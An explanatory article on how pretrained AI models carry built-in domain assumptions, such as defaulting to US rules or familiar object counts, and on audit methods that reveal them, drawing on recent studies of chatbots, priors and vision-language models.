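# Built-in domain-specific assumptions in pretrained models: locating and auditing them

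## What a built-in assumption is

A built-in assumption is something a pretrained model treats as true or likely in a domain before the input gives evidence for it. A domain is a subject area with its own facts and rules, such as tax law, medicine or planetary motion. A pretrained model is a neural network that developers have trained on a large body of text, images or other data before anyone uses it for a particular purpose. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, and this builds in assumptions about every subject the data touched on.

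Suppose a user types "unemployment insurance and its coverage" into a chatbot and names no country. A cautious chatbot would compare several countries or ask which one the user means. Another might describe the US rules as if the user had asked for them, which would give a user in Germany a fluent answer that does not apply to her. The prompt comes from *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026), an audit in which chatbots tended to answer questions in English for the United States and questions in Chinese for China. The paper also cites a press report from the 2026 tax season about accountants who had to correct AI-generated advice that applied American tax rules to Canadians.

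Researchers call a prompt underspecified when it omits a fact that the right answer depends on. The model's default is the value it fills in for the missing fact.

### Three meanings of the phrase

The unemployment reply shows the most familiar kind of built-in assumption, a default or association about the content of a domain. A default fills in something the prompt leaves out. An association makes the model treat one thing as more likely when another is mentioned. A clinical model would have such an association if a patient's race changed its estimate of the risk of violence. One can state a default or an association as a claim about the world and check whether it is true. If the claim is a matter of degree, it is a prior, meaning the probabilities a model behaves as if it held before seeing the evidence in the prompt.

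An inductive bias is a learner's preference for some generalisations over others that fit the same examples equally well. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a learner who is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess what other strings are valid. One learner guesses "3,4 -> 5" because it assumes the string is about the number line, while another guesses "3,4 -> 3" because it prefers strings that share characters with the original. Both guesses fit the evidence, so they differ only because the learners have different biases.

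A model can have accurate expectations about a domain but an unhelpful inductive bias in it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on simulated planetary orbits. The network predicted the planets' positions well, but after further training on a few examples of gravitational force, it did not generalise according to Newton's law. They describe this as a missing world model. A world model, in their sense, is a set of underlying states (here the planets' positions, velocities and masses) with a rule that assigns each input to one of them.

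The phrase can also refer to internal machinery that a model uses for one domain only. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for it in six language models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks from language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they estimated which neurons (single units of the network) mattered most and kept the top 0.1%. The overlap between these sets averaged 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. When they disabled the neurons of one task, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in its domain, compared with 2.5% on tasks outside it. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece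 of text through only a few of their many sub-networks. In all 24 configurations, the neurons most relevant to a domain overlapped more within the domain than across domains.

A model can have machinery of this sort without having a default. Han and colleagues found their neurons using pairs of nearly identical inputs that have different correct answers. In one pair, one scene contains a calm lake, which reflects sunlight, and the other contains ploughed earth, which absorbs it. A neuron scores highly if its activity differs between the two inputs and the model's answer is sensitive to that difference. Such a neuron therefore matters to both answers without favouring either. Before measuring, Han and colleagues also dropped every item on which the model got either version wrong, which removed any item where a strong default had overridden the text.

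The machinery for a computation also doesn't imply an inductive bias. A researcher might know exactly which neurons carry out two-digit addition and still not know which rule the model would infer from "1,2 -> 3".

The inference also fails in reverse, since a model can answer for the United States by default without having any neurons dedicated to American law. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) examines when a domain gets its own neurons. As the title suggests, a researcher may be able to read information out of a model without finding a separate part to remove.

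### Why no learner can do without assumptions

Learning theory gives a reason to think that every model must assume something. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learning methods by their errors on cases outside the training data. Loosely speaking, for any two methods, the first does better than the second under "as many" possible truths as the reverse. This holds even if one method consists of testing several candidates and choosing the worst. The result is one of the no-free-lunch theorems.

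In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate the idea with a learner that predicts, on each of three mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Over the eight histories it is therefore right half the time, which is what you would expect from flipping a coin.

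A learner who treats every possible function from inputs to labels as equally likely, which sounds neutral, learns nothing about unseen cases. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) shows this by counting the functions. With $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible labels, there are $k^n$ functions. After the learner has seen the labels of $m$ inputs, $k^{n-m}$ functions remain, all still equally likely. Suppose oatmeal comes in eight kinds, each either tasty or not, and the learner has tried six. Then $2^2 = 4$ functions remain, and for each untried kind, two of them give the label "tasty" and two do not.

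Critics have disputed how much the original theorem proves. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that weighting all possible truths equally amounts to assuming a world where the past carries no information about the future. It is hardly surprising that all methods perform equally well in such a world. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that he was recommending equal weights. He uses them as a mathematical tool, and his main point is that a method does well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the problems it is used on.

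Even if the objection holds, any fixed rule that turns data into predictions does badly in some situation where another rule does well. Every such rule therefore has an inductive bias, whether or not anyone chose it.

Searching for a model without assumptions is therefore a waste of an auditor's time. The auditor has to determine which assumptions a model has and whether they suit the intended use. For example, a model that defaults to American tax law is useful to an office in Ohio but can mislead one in Ontario.

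### A worked example

Whether a default is reasonable also depends on how easily evidence overrides it. The numbers in this example are made up for illustration.

Suppose that three quarters of the people who ask a chatbot about unemployment insurance in English live in the United States. The prior probability of a US user is then 0.75. Now suppose the prompt contains a cue, perhaps the spelling "labour", that is nine times as likely to come from a user elsewhere as from a user in the United States. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior for each possibility by the likelihood of the cue under that possibility, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

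$$P(\text{US} \mid \text{cue}) = \frac{0.75 \times 1}{0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 9} = \frac{0.75}{3} = 0.25$$

The probability of a US user has fallen from three in four to one in four. A model that still answers for the United States, exactly as it would have done without the cue, is ignoring the evidence. ("Elsewhere" covers many countries, so the United States might remain the likeliest single one. At 0.25 that is a reason to ask the user.)

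A real model's prior is unknown, which makes the diagnosis harder. If the model had started from 0.95, the same cue would have lowered the probability only to about 0.68, and an American answer would have been a correct inference from an extreme prior. A second, independent cue of the same strength would have lowered it to 0.19. An auditor therefore needs to vary the amount of evidence to tell a strong prior from a failure to update.

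In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small open models 50 variants of prompts like "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and measured the probability of each outcome. Every model gave heads a higher probability than tails. They then stated in the prompt how often the coin lands on heads. This had little effect on models without instruction training, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%. Sequences of actual flips had much more effect, and Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors.

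In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found more problems with the updating itself. They showed coin flips one at a time to seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. The estimates usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to the middle, while larger models' estimates frequently went too far towards certainty. None of these models is a current frontier system, and estimating from coin flips is much simpler than inferring a user's country.

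### Where assumptions come from

Training data is the obvious source of built-in assumptions. Wang and Suresh suggest that English terms such as "income tax" may often appear near the names of American agencies and statutes, which would make a model more likely to continue with American rules. They note that non-English text made up only about 8% of the pretraining data of Llama 3, a family of models from Meta. Data can also shape an inductive bias. Griffiths and colleagues describe a network trained on many small sorting tasks, which should come to prefer whichever feature decides the category in those tasks, such as shape or colour. They conclude that a pretrained network can have entirely different biases from the same kind of network before training.

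A network's architecture, the arrangement of its units and connections, also makes some patterns easier to learn than others. The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, learns dependencies between distant words better than the recurrent networks that came before it. Tokenisation, the step that cuts text into the words and word fragments (tokens) a model works with, can also favour one answer. Some of the models that Gupta and colleagues tested need two tokens for "tails", an imbalance they connect with the lean towards heads. They corrected for it when they computed the probabilities.

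Developers then usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a narrower set of data, such as examples of good answers or human ratings. Wang and Suresh raise the possibility that American raters and product teams strengthen American defaults at this stage. Fine-tuning can also weaken an assumption. In the coin experiments, instruction-trained models responded somewhat more to a stated bias, though they still favoured heads.

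Some assumptions enter only at deployment. An operator can place a standing instruction, called a system prompt, before the user's message. When Wang and Suresh used a system prompt that demanded a single answer, the models committed to one country far more often. Vendors may also add instructions, filters or local settings that outsiders cannot see. Wang and Suresh therefore say their results describe deployed chatbots, which might behave differently from the weights alone, and they do not claim to know which source produced the defaults they observed.

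### Terms for the methods

An auditor's options depend first on their access to the model. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property from activations, such as the country a text is about. Vafa and colleagues point out that a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, especially when many different properties can be read from the same activations. Their "inductive bias probe" is instead a test that fits a model to small artificial datasets and examines how it extrapolates from them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active units, called latents. Researchers can interpret many of these latents.

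Ablation removes or replaces part of a model's activations to see how its output changes. Han and colleagues used it to disable the neurons of one task and test the model on another. Steering adds to the activations along a chosen direction to strengthen or weaken a concept. Griffiths and colleagues describe how researchers extract a vector from a few worked examples and insert it into a new context. The model then produces the antonym of each word, although nothing in the prompt indicates that it should.

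All these methods can mislead, and nobody has a list of an ordinary model's actual assumptions to check the findings against. Researchers therefore train a belief, flaw or behaviour into a model on purpose and score an audit by whether it finds this planted assumption.

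## Tests that leave information out

The most direct way to find a model's default assumption is to leave a fact out of a prompt and record what the model fills in. The rest of the prompt must not hint at that fact. A question about tax filing, for example, can't mention the IRS, because that would reveal the country. The auditor then sorts the answers by what each one assumes, with separate categories for answers that cover several possibilities or avoid choosing.

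Some hints can't be removed. A prompt has to be in some language, and its language is weak evidence about where the user lives. An auditor can deal with this by asking the same question in two languages and comparing the answers.

### Which country's rules a chatbot assumes

Wang and Suresh used 60 short phrases about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Tax filing and payment procedures". The phrases named no country, statute or agency, and a bilingual researcher wrote each one in English and Chinese. Seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones, answered every phrase in both languages under three conditions: with no system prompt from the researchers, with one that asked for a helpful, direct and concise answer, and with one that demanded a single best response. One bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 responses by the country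 they assumed, without knowing which model had written each one.

The table gives the percentage of responses in each category for two of the conditions. Results with the "helpful" prompt were broadly similar to those with no system prompt, although the Chinese-developed models gave more generic answers.

| System prompt | Developers | Language | US | China | Another jurisdiction | Several | Generic |
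|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | American | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| None | American | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| None | Chinese | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| None | Chinese | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| Single answer | American | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Single answer | American | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
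| Single answer | Chinese | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Single answer | Chinese | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of responses in English across all seven models assumed US rules, and 53.3% of responses in Chinese assumed China's. The language of the question mattered much more than the developer's nationality. In English, the Chinese-developed models chose US rules more often than the American ones did, partly because the American ones more often chose a third jurisdiction.

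Demanding a single answer pushed English responses strongly towards the United States. But when Chinese-developed models answered in Chinese, the share of answers that assumed China fell from 61.7% to 46.1%, while the share of generic answers rose from 17.8% to 47.2%. A forced choice is therefore an unreliable guide to what a model would have assumed without the instruction.

Models differed widely in how often they assumed one country's rules. With the three conditions combined, GPT-5.4 assumed US rules in 25% of its English responses, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 43%, Llama 3.1 8B in 49% and Gemini 3 Flash in 54%. None of them did so in more than about 2% of its Chinese responses. Qwen3-8B assumed Chinese rules in 38% of its Chinese responses, DeepSeek-Chat in 48% and Qwen3.5-9B in 68%, compared with at most 7% of their English responses. These figures count only the developer's home country, so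 they don't show, for example, how often Gemini assumed Chinese rules when the question was in Chinese. However, Wang and Suresh report that English made US rules more likely and Chinese made Chinese rules more likely in all seven models under all three conditions.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Under the single-answer prompt, the American models assumed China 57.9 percentage points more often in Chinese than in English. When Wang and Suresh resampled the models and prompts, the 95% interval for this gap ran from 20.4 to 84.6 points, which is very wide, as expected with four models.

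To check the labels, a second bilingual coder independently labelled 150 of the responses and agreed with the first on 125. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.78. It was slightly lower, at 0.72, when the labels recorded only whether a response assumed a single jurisdiction. This suggests that the coders disagreed mostly about whether a response assumed a single jurisdiction, and seldom about which one.

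The results describe deployed chatbots, not the weights alone. Wang and Suresh don't claim to have isolated the effect of language, since a translated phrase can differ from the original in other ways. Real users also often give more context than a bare phrase, and can answer a follow-up question.

The audit contains no contrary cues, so it can't show how easily such cues would change a model's default. Its percentages also aren't the probabilities a model assigns to each country, because Wang and Suresh set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to 0.1. At that setting a model almost always gives its most likely answer, so it might answer for the United States every time even if it assigned an American user only a slightly higher probability than the alternatives.

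### Recovering a whole prior

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) adapted a technique from cognitive psychology that aims to recover all of a model's prior probabilities. In-context learning means that a model uses information in its prompt without any change to its weights. The technique repeats this many times, using each answer to determine the next question.

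In one example, the researcher tells the model a man's current age and asks for his total lifespan. Suppose the model guesses 78. The researcher then draws a random age between 1 and 78, perhaps 52, and asks the same question about a man of 52. If the model now guesses 81, the researcher draws the next age from between 1 and 81, and so on. After enough rounds, the guesses should no longer depend on the first age. The researcher runs many such chains and collects the last guess from each, which gives a distribution of lifespans.

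This distribution is the model's prior if each guess is a random sample from the posterior, meaning the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives once the model has seen the data. Write $h$ for the current guess, $d$ for the data generated from it and $h'$ for the next guess. If $h$ follows the prior $p(h)$, then $h'$ does too:

$$\sum_{d} p(h' \mid d) \sum_{h} p(d \mid h)\,p(h) \;=\; \sum_{d} p(h' \mid d)\,p(d) \;=\; p(h')$$

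The inner sum is the step that generates data from a guess, and the outer sum is the step that makes a new guess from the data. A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there. It will also get there from other starting points, as long as every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other. This procedure, known as Gibbs sampling, also requires the researcher's rule for generating data to match the one the model assumes. If the model assumed the men in the lifespan example were hospital patients, uniformly random ages would be the wrong data.

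Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. They chose problems that psychologists had already studied in people with the same technique, such as estimating how strongly a protein affects a gene. The model's priors looked similar to the human ones by eye. Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether the recovered priors could predict GPT-4's answers to new causal questions. For proteins that switch a gene on, predictions from the recovered prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that suppress a gene, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72. The recovered prior's typical error was slightly smaller than the uniform prior's for proteins that switch a gene on, but slightly larger for those that suppress one. These results are only modest evidence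 that GPT-4 used the priors the chains recovered.

The coin problem gave an odder result. In each round GPT-4 received the outcome of 10 flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. The chains drifted to the extremes, which would mean GPT-4 has a built-in assumption that most coins land almost always on heads or almost always on tails.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose a model has no prior about coins and scales up what it sees, so that 7 heads in 10 becomes 70 in 100. The next 10 flips will usually differ a little from 7 heads, and the model will copy that new proportion. The proportion wanders until a round produces all heads or all tails, after which it can't change. Because the expected number of heads stays the same from round to round, a chain that starts at 7 heads has a 70% chance of ending at all heads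 and a 30% chance of ending at all tails. The researcher might mistake the resulting two-peaked distribution for a prior, although the procedure alone produced it.

Twelve rounds are enough for most of this drift. For a coin with probability $p$ of heads, $p(1-p)$ is largest when the coin is fair and zero when it always lands on the same side. Under pure copying, this quantity shrinks by a tenth per round on average, so about 28% of its starting value is left after twelve rounds.

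Cui and Yu test for this problem by starting the chains from different places. Chains that sample from a posterior should end with the same distribution wherever they start, while a copying model's final distribution will depend on the start. They tested six models. GPT-4o-mini's results varied with the starting point almost exactly as expected from copying, even though the temperature was set to 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each gave the same distribution from every start, and none had peaks at the two extremes. The two Claude models' estimates clustered around a fair coin, and Llama's leaned towards tails.

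A model can also pass this test without revealing a believable prior. GPT-4o ended at all heads from every starting point. Cui and Yu found that it tended to avoid predicting zero heads, so its chains could get stuck at all heads but not at zero heads. They don't interpret the result as a prior that coins always land on heads. Gemma 2 2B instead avoided predicting all heads.

On the lifespan question, all six models gave similar distributions whatever the starting age. The lifespan that best fits meeting a man of 40 is 40 years, so copying the starting age would give an absurd answer, and no model did this. The technique therefore seems more trustworthy for quantities where the model clearly adds information that isn't in the prompt. This evidence covers only two tasks and models from 2024.

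### Stated and working assumptions

Asking a model directly about its assumptions is much easier than running chains, but its answer may differ from the assumption it applies in other tasks.

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, compared stated and working priors on medical prediction. They used linear models, which predict an outcome by multiplying each feature of a patient by a weight and adding up the results. To get the stated prior, they asked a language model to guess the mean and standard deviation of each weight, using 100 rewordings of the request. To get the working prior, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo invented feature values with no examples and told it to predict the outcomes as a linear model would. They then calculated which weights would have produced its predictions.

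The two priors differed on all five medical datasets. The distances between them ranged from 0.15 for thyroid disease to 0.39 for urinary tract infections, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 is the maximum difference. The working weights often clustered around zero, as if the features hardly affected the outcome. The stated priors contained more useful information. On infection data that had never been public, stated priors from three language models gave better predictions than an uninformative prior at every training set size. Capstick and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-turbo had relevant knowledge but did not use it when predicting.

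The second task may also have been too hard. Language models can find it difficult to produce numbers that fall on a consistent line, and weak arithmetic could hide an assumption that the model would apply in ordinary prose. After Capstick and colleagues added real examples to the prompt, the predictions were roughly linear for only two of the four datasets they could test. Of those two, the model's updating approximated Bayes' rule for diabetes but not for heart disease.

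Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap on problems with simple arithmetic. They gave models the same facts as a multiple-choice question and as a text to complete. One problem gave rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff, separately for surgical wards and for everyone else. As a multiple-choice question, Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct probability that a worker called Sam had anxiety, with 99.96% confidence. In an open conversation, it picked anxiety as Sam's most likely condition on the grounds that it was the most common, but a few lines later it calculated 14.6% for burnout and 10.5% for anxiety.

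The prompt in that case contained all the necessary facts, so the error wasn't strictly a default. It still matters for anyone who audits defaults with a questionnaire, because the model could answer a question about probabilities correctly and still not use those probabilities when it wrote.

In a larger comparison, on gender, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually does 22 jobs and household tasks, and put the same questions to eight language models (*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*). Then, without mentioning gender, they asked the models to write scripts and other media about an American, Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian person doing each task, and recorded the main character's gender.

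When asked directly, the five general-purpose models matched the survey fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.81. When writing, the models shifted towards men by 0.72 points on a scale from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women). For the general-purpose models, the share of men was roughly 44% when they were asked directly and 66% in the media they generated. The largest change was for cooks, from 16% male to 79%.

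A model with one consistent estimate could still show some gap of this kind. If it estimates that 60% of waiters are men and always writes the most likely case, all of its waiters will be men. This can't explain the result for cooks, because a model that estimated that most cooks are women and wrote the most likely case would have written about women.

Kazemi and colleagues point to film and television, where men make up about 75% of characters according to earlier content analyses. A model trained on scripts might have learned accurately both who cooks and who appears on screen, and would apply one assumption or the other depending on the type of request. Six of the eight models shifted towards men by a statistically significant amount when writing. Sarvam-M, adapted for India, also leaned towards men, but not significantly. UlizaLlama3, adapted for Swahili, shifted slightly towards women,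 which fits this account because its developers had fine-tuned it on conversations dominated by pregnant women and new mothers.

The language of the prompt changed the result here too. With English prompts about Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian characters, the shift was small and not statistically significant. It was four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but there was no effect in Hausa. An auditor who tested only in English would have missed most of the shift.

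Instructions didn't reliably correct the skew. When Kazemi and colleagues told the models to include a balanced range of genders, or not to default to a male protagonist, nearly all of them overshot towards women. The correlation between GPT-5.1's characters and the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22 with the first instruction and to −0.09 with the second. Asking the models to match the country's actual demographics avoided the overshoot but didn't reliably improve the results.

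The survey is an imperfect benchmark. Kazemi and colleagues recruited through Facebook, which skews the sample towards younger, urban and more educated people, and only 30 respondents were American. Comparing what the models say when asked with what they write depends less on the survey, because the models produce both.

### When irrelevant text changes the default

All these tests assume that a model has a fairly stable default that an incomplete prompt will reveal. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, tested this assumption by adding text that should make no difference.

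Kumar and colleagues used 360 sentences with a missing pronoun, such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." Five open models, including GPT OSS 20B and Llama 3.1 8B, had to choose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun. Nothing in the sentence reveals the mechanic's gender, so the choice should reflect the model's default. In other runs, they first added a sentence in which the mechanic tells the customer that "her" car will be ready in the morning, which indicates the customer's gender but gives no evidence about the mechanic's.

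The extra sentence had a large effect in every model. A feminine pronoun for the customer made a feminine pronoun for the mechanic more likely, and a masculine one usually made it less likely, though by a smaller amount. Sentences on unrelated subjects without any pronouns changed the answers much less. GPT OSS 20B showed almost no overall preference between the pronouns when the sentence stood alone, so an auditor might have declared it unbiased, but it was especially sensitive to the irrelevant pronoun.

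The added text also weakened the link between pronoun choices and stereotypes. For sentences on their own, the choices of four of the five models correlated with published ratings of how feminine people consider each role. When another sentence came first, only Llama's choices still correlated significantly with the ratings, and only if that sentence contained a masculine pronoun. Even without the extra sentence, the order in which the prompt listed the two pronouns generally predicted the choice better than the stereotype did.

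A tendency to repeat the last pronoun would be fairly easy to correct for. Kumar and colleagues therefore tested mathematically whether a model's answers could be treated as a fixed default that the context merely shifts. Between 19% and 52% of sentence pairs failed this test, depending on the model, and in those pairs the model's choice depended on the particular pronoun in a way that repetition couldn't explain. These figures are somewhat unstable. For GPT OSS 20B, more than a quarter of pairs failed when the masculine option came first, compared with 3% when the feminine option did.

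Kumar and colleagues didn't run the same experiment on people, so it isn't clear how much of this sensitivity is specific to language models. Their sentences are also artificial, and they tested only gender. A default about jurisdiction may be more robust, since the pattern Wang and Suresh found held across 60 topics and three system prompts. But Wang and Suresh's prompts were bare phrases, whereas a real question about unemployment insurance might come after several paragraphs on something else.

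## Tests that contradict what the model expects

To measure how easily evidence overrides a default, a researcher gives the model clear evidence against a familiar fact and checks which one the answer matches. A picture of a dog with five legs works well because the legs are easy to count. A model that weights the picture properly should answer five, even if it assigned a probability near 1 to dogs having four legs before it received the picture.

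The model must already know the familiar fact, because otherwise it has no expectation to override, and people must be able to see the change. The researcher also has to look at which wrong answers the model gives. If the familiar count is four, a wrong answer of "four" suggests that prior knowledge displaced the evidence, while "seven" suggests a counting mistake.

### Altered pictures of familiar things

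Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, altered pictures of well-known subjects and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They tested five vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On a set of unaltered pictures, all five identified the subjects and gave the right numbers every time. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the ones that would be correct for the unaltered subject.

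| Subject | Example of a change | Correct (%) | Familiar answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | A fifth leg on a puma | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Game boards | An extra row on a Sudoku grid | 2.26 | 93.45 |
| Logos | A fourth stripe on the Adidas logo | 6.13 | 92.99 |
| Flags | A missing star | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44 | 43.45 |
| Chess pieces | A missing piece in the starting position | 26.25 | 67.92 |
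| Optical illusions | Two circles that really do differ in size | 50.87 | 49.05 |

The overall average overstates how well the models did. The illusions required only a yes or no, and half of those pictures were unaltered, so a model could score 50% by always giving the textbook answer. Without the illusions, the average is about 11%. Vo and colleagues invented the patterned grids, so no model could have known them from training. The expected number in a grid comes from the neighbouring cells, so an error isn't evidence of a built-in assumption about the world.

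Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Accuracy was 100% on the original pictures and 25.11% on the altered ones. The correct answer was always yes for an original and no for an altered picture, so a general tendency to say yes would produce the same pattern, which weakens this evidence. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) left out yes-or-no questions because vision-language models are known to have that tendency.

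Removing the background raised counting accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut the share of familiar answers from 75.70% to 35.12%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background helps a model recognise the subject, which makes the familiar answer more likely. But the share of other wrong answers grew from about 7% to 27%, which suggests that the models also had trouble counting.

The pictures weren't ambiguous. People counted an altered animal's legs correctly 93.75% of the time after seeing it for two seconds, and 50% of the time even after seeing it for only a fifth of a second.

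### Separating poor counting from prior knowledge

Every altered animal in that experiment had exactly one extra leg. A model could answer four for a five-legged puma because it missed a leg, or because it ignored the picture and recalled how many legs pumas have. We can't tell which error a model made from its share of familiar answers.

Alzahrani and colleagues designed CounterCount to separate the two explanations. It contains 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part. In many pairs the number changes by more than one, as when a giraffe has five heads. Most of the numbers are small, because models count small numbers most reliably. Sixteen models chose from four options: the correct number, the usual number and two others. Their average accuracy was 91.6% on the unaltered pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%.

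When the models answered wrongly on altered pictures, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced it about a third of the time. The usual number still made up about 74% of errors when the models completed a sentence without any options, so the options didn't create the effect.

Pictures with parts removed provide the best evidence against simple oversight, because a model can't count four legs on a three-legged dog by overlooking some. Models gave the usual number for 64–67% of these pictures, compared with 22–36% of pictures with parts added.

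Some of the errors still look like poor counting. Accuracy on altered pictures was 69% when the correct number was two and 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on unaltered pictures didn't fall in this way, although a spider's eight legs should be just as hard to count in an unaltered picture. The models probably got many of the unaltered pictures right because they already knew the number.

The failure persists in models from 2026. The sixteen models tested on CounterCount included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both released that summer. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on unaltered pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, had the highest accuracy on altered pictures, 64.6%. These scores don't show how much models have improved since 2025, because CounterCount uses different pictures and a guess among its four options is right a quarter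 of the time.

Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for these results. Switching it on for four open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points on average. They didn't report this comparison for the two commercial models, which might have gained more.

Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name alone can't explain why the model gives the usual number. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, which suggests that recognising the subject in the picture is part of the cause. The gain is small, possibly because a sharp feather or paw is still enough to identify the animal.

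Warnings helped about as little. Average accuracy reached 53.8% when the prompt included a warning that some images were digitally altered and an instruction to count only what was visible. In the experiment by Vo and colleagues, an instruction not to assume anything from prior knowledge added just 1.87 points.

### Likely words in place of correct ones

A similar conflict can arise in text, where the model's expectation may be about which words are common rather than about facts. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) tested one model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on tasks that have a single correct answer and need no outside knowledge.

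In the counting task, the model had to count the letters in a row of identical letters. It did well when the length was a multiple of ten and scored 0% at most other lengths. In the acronym task, it had to join the first letters of words such as "Counter Affairs Trigram". It did better when the result was a common word.

The third task was a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. Given "jogjefm" and told to move each letter back by one, the model correctly decoded and wrote out the letters i, n, f, i, d, e, l, but then gave the answer as "infield" instead of "infidel". The correct word starts with the token "inf", but the model produced the more likely token "in" and continued from there.

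Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. They added the instruction "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt, and separately they fine-tuned a single layer of the network on examples of each task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Original model | With the instruction | After fine-tuning one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 11.5 | 49.2 | 72.3 |
| Shift cipher | 31.9 | 34.5 | 99.4 |
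| Acronyms | 12.8 | 46.3 | 99.9 |

The instruction contains no guidance on how to count or form an acronym, so the large gains on those two tasks suggest that the model could already find many of the answers but that its preference for common outputs had kept it from giving them. The gain on the cipher was slight, so this kind of instruction is not a reliable fix even within one model.

Zhang and colleagues chose fine-tuning examples that shared no answers with the test. A model that correctly reported 43 letters had never been trained to answer 43, so it couldn't have memorised a link between that number and some feature of the prompt. They conclude that the model's activations already contained what it needed to find the answer.

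Reading the answer directly from the activations with a linear probe didn't confirm this. The probe was accurate when the same answers occurred in its training and test data, but its accuracy fell to 0% when they didn't. This suggests that the probe had memorised answers instead of finding them in the model.

The case for hidden knowledge therefore depends partly on the fine-tuning, but 2,000 to 8,000 training examples might also teach a model to do a task better. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two tasks whose answers are all rare in ordinary text: multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a requested number of letters. Fine-tuning helped much less on these tasks, which is expected if its main effect elsewhere was to remove a preference for common answers. But multiplication is also harder to learn than joining first letters, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The counting errors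 are more persuasive evidence, because after fine-tuning the model no longer did especially well on multiples of ten and its accuracy declined as the rows got longer.

### Ruling out inability

A model might give the familiar answer because it can't detect the evidence against it. This would be reasonable under Bayes' rule, just as someone who glimpses a dog in fog should guess that it has four legs. An auditor therefore has to check whether the model could have used the evidence.

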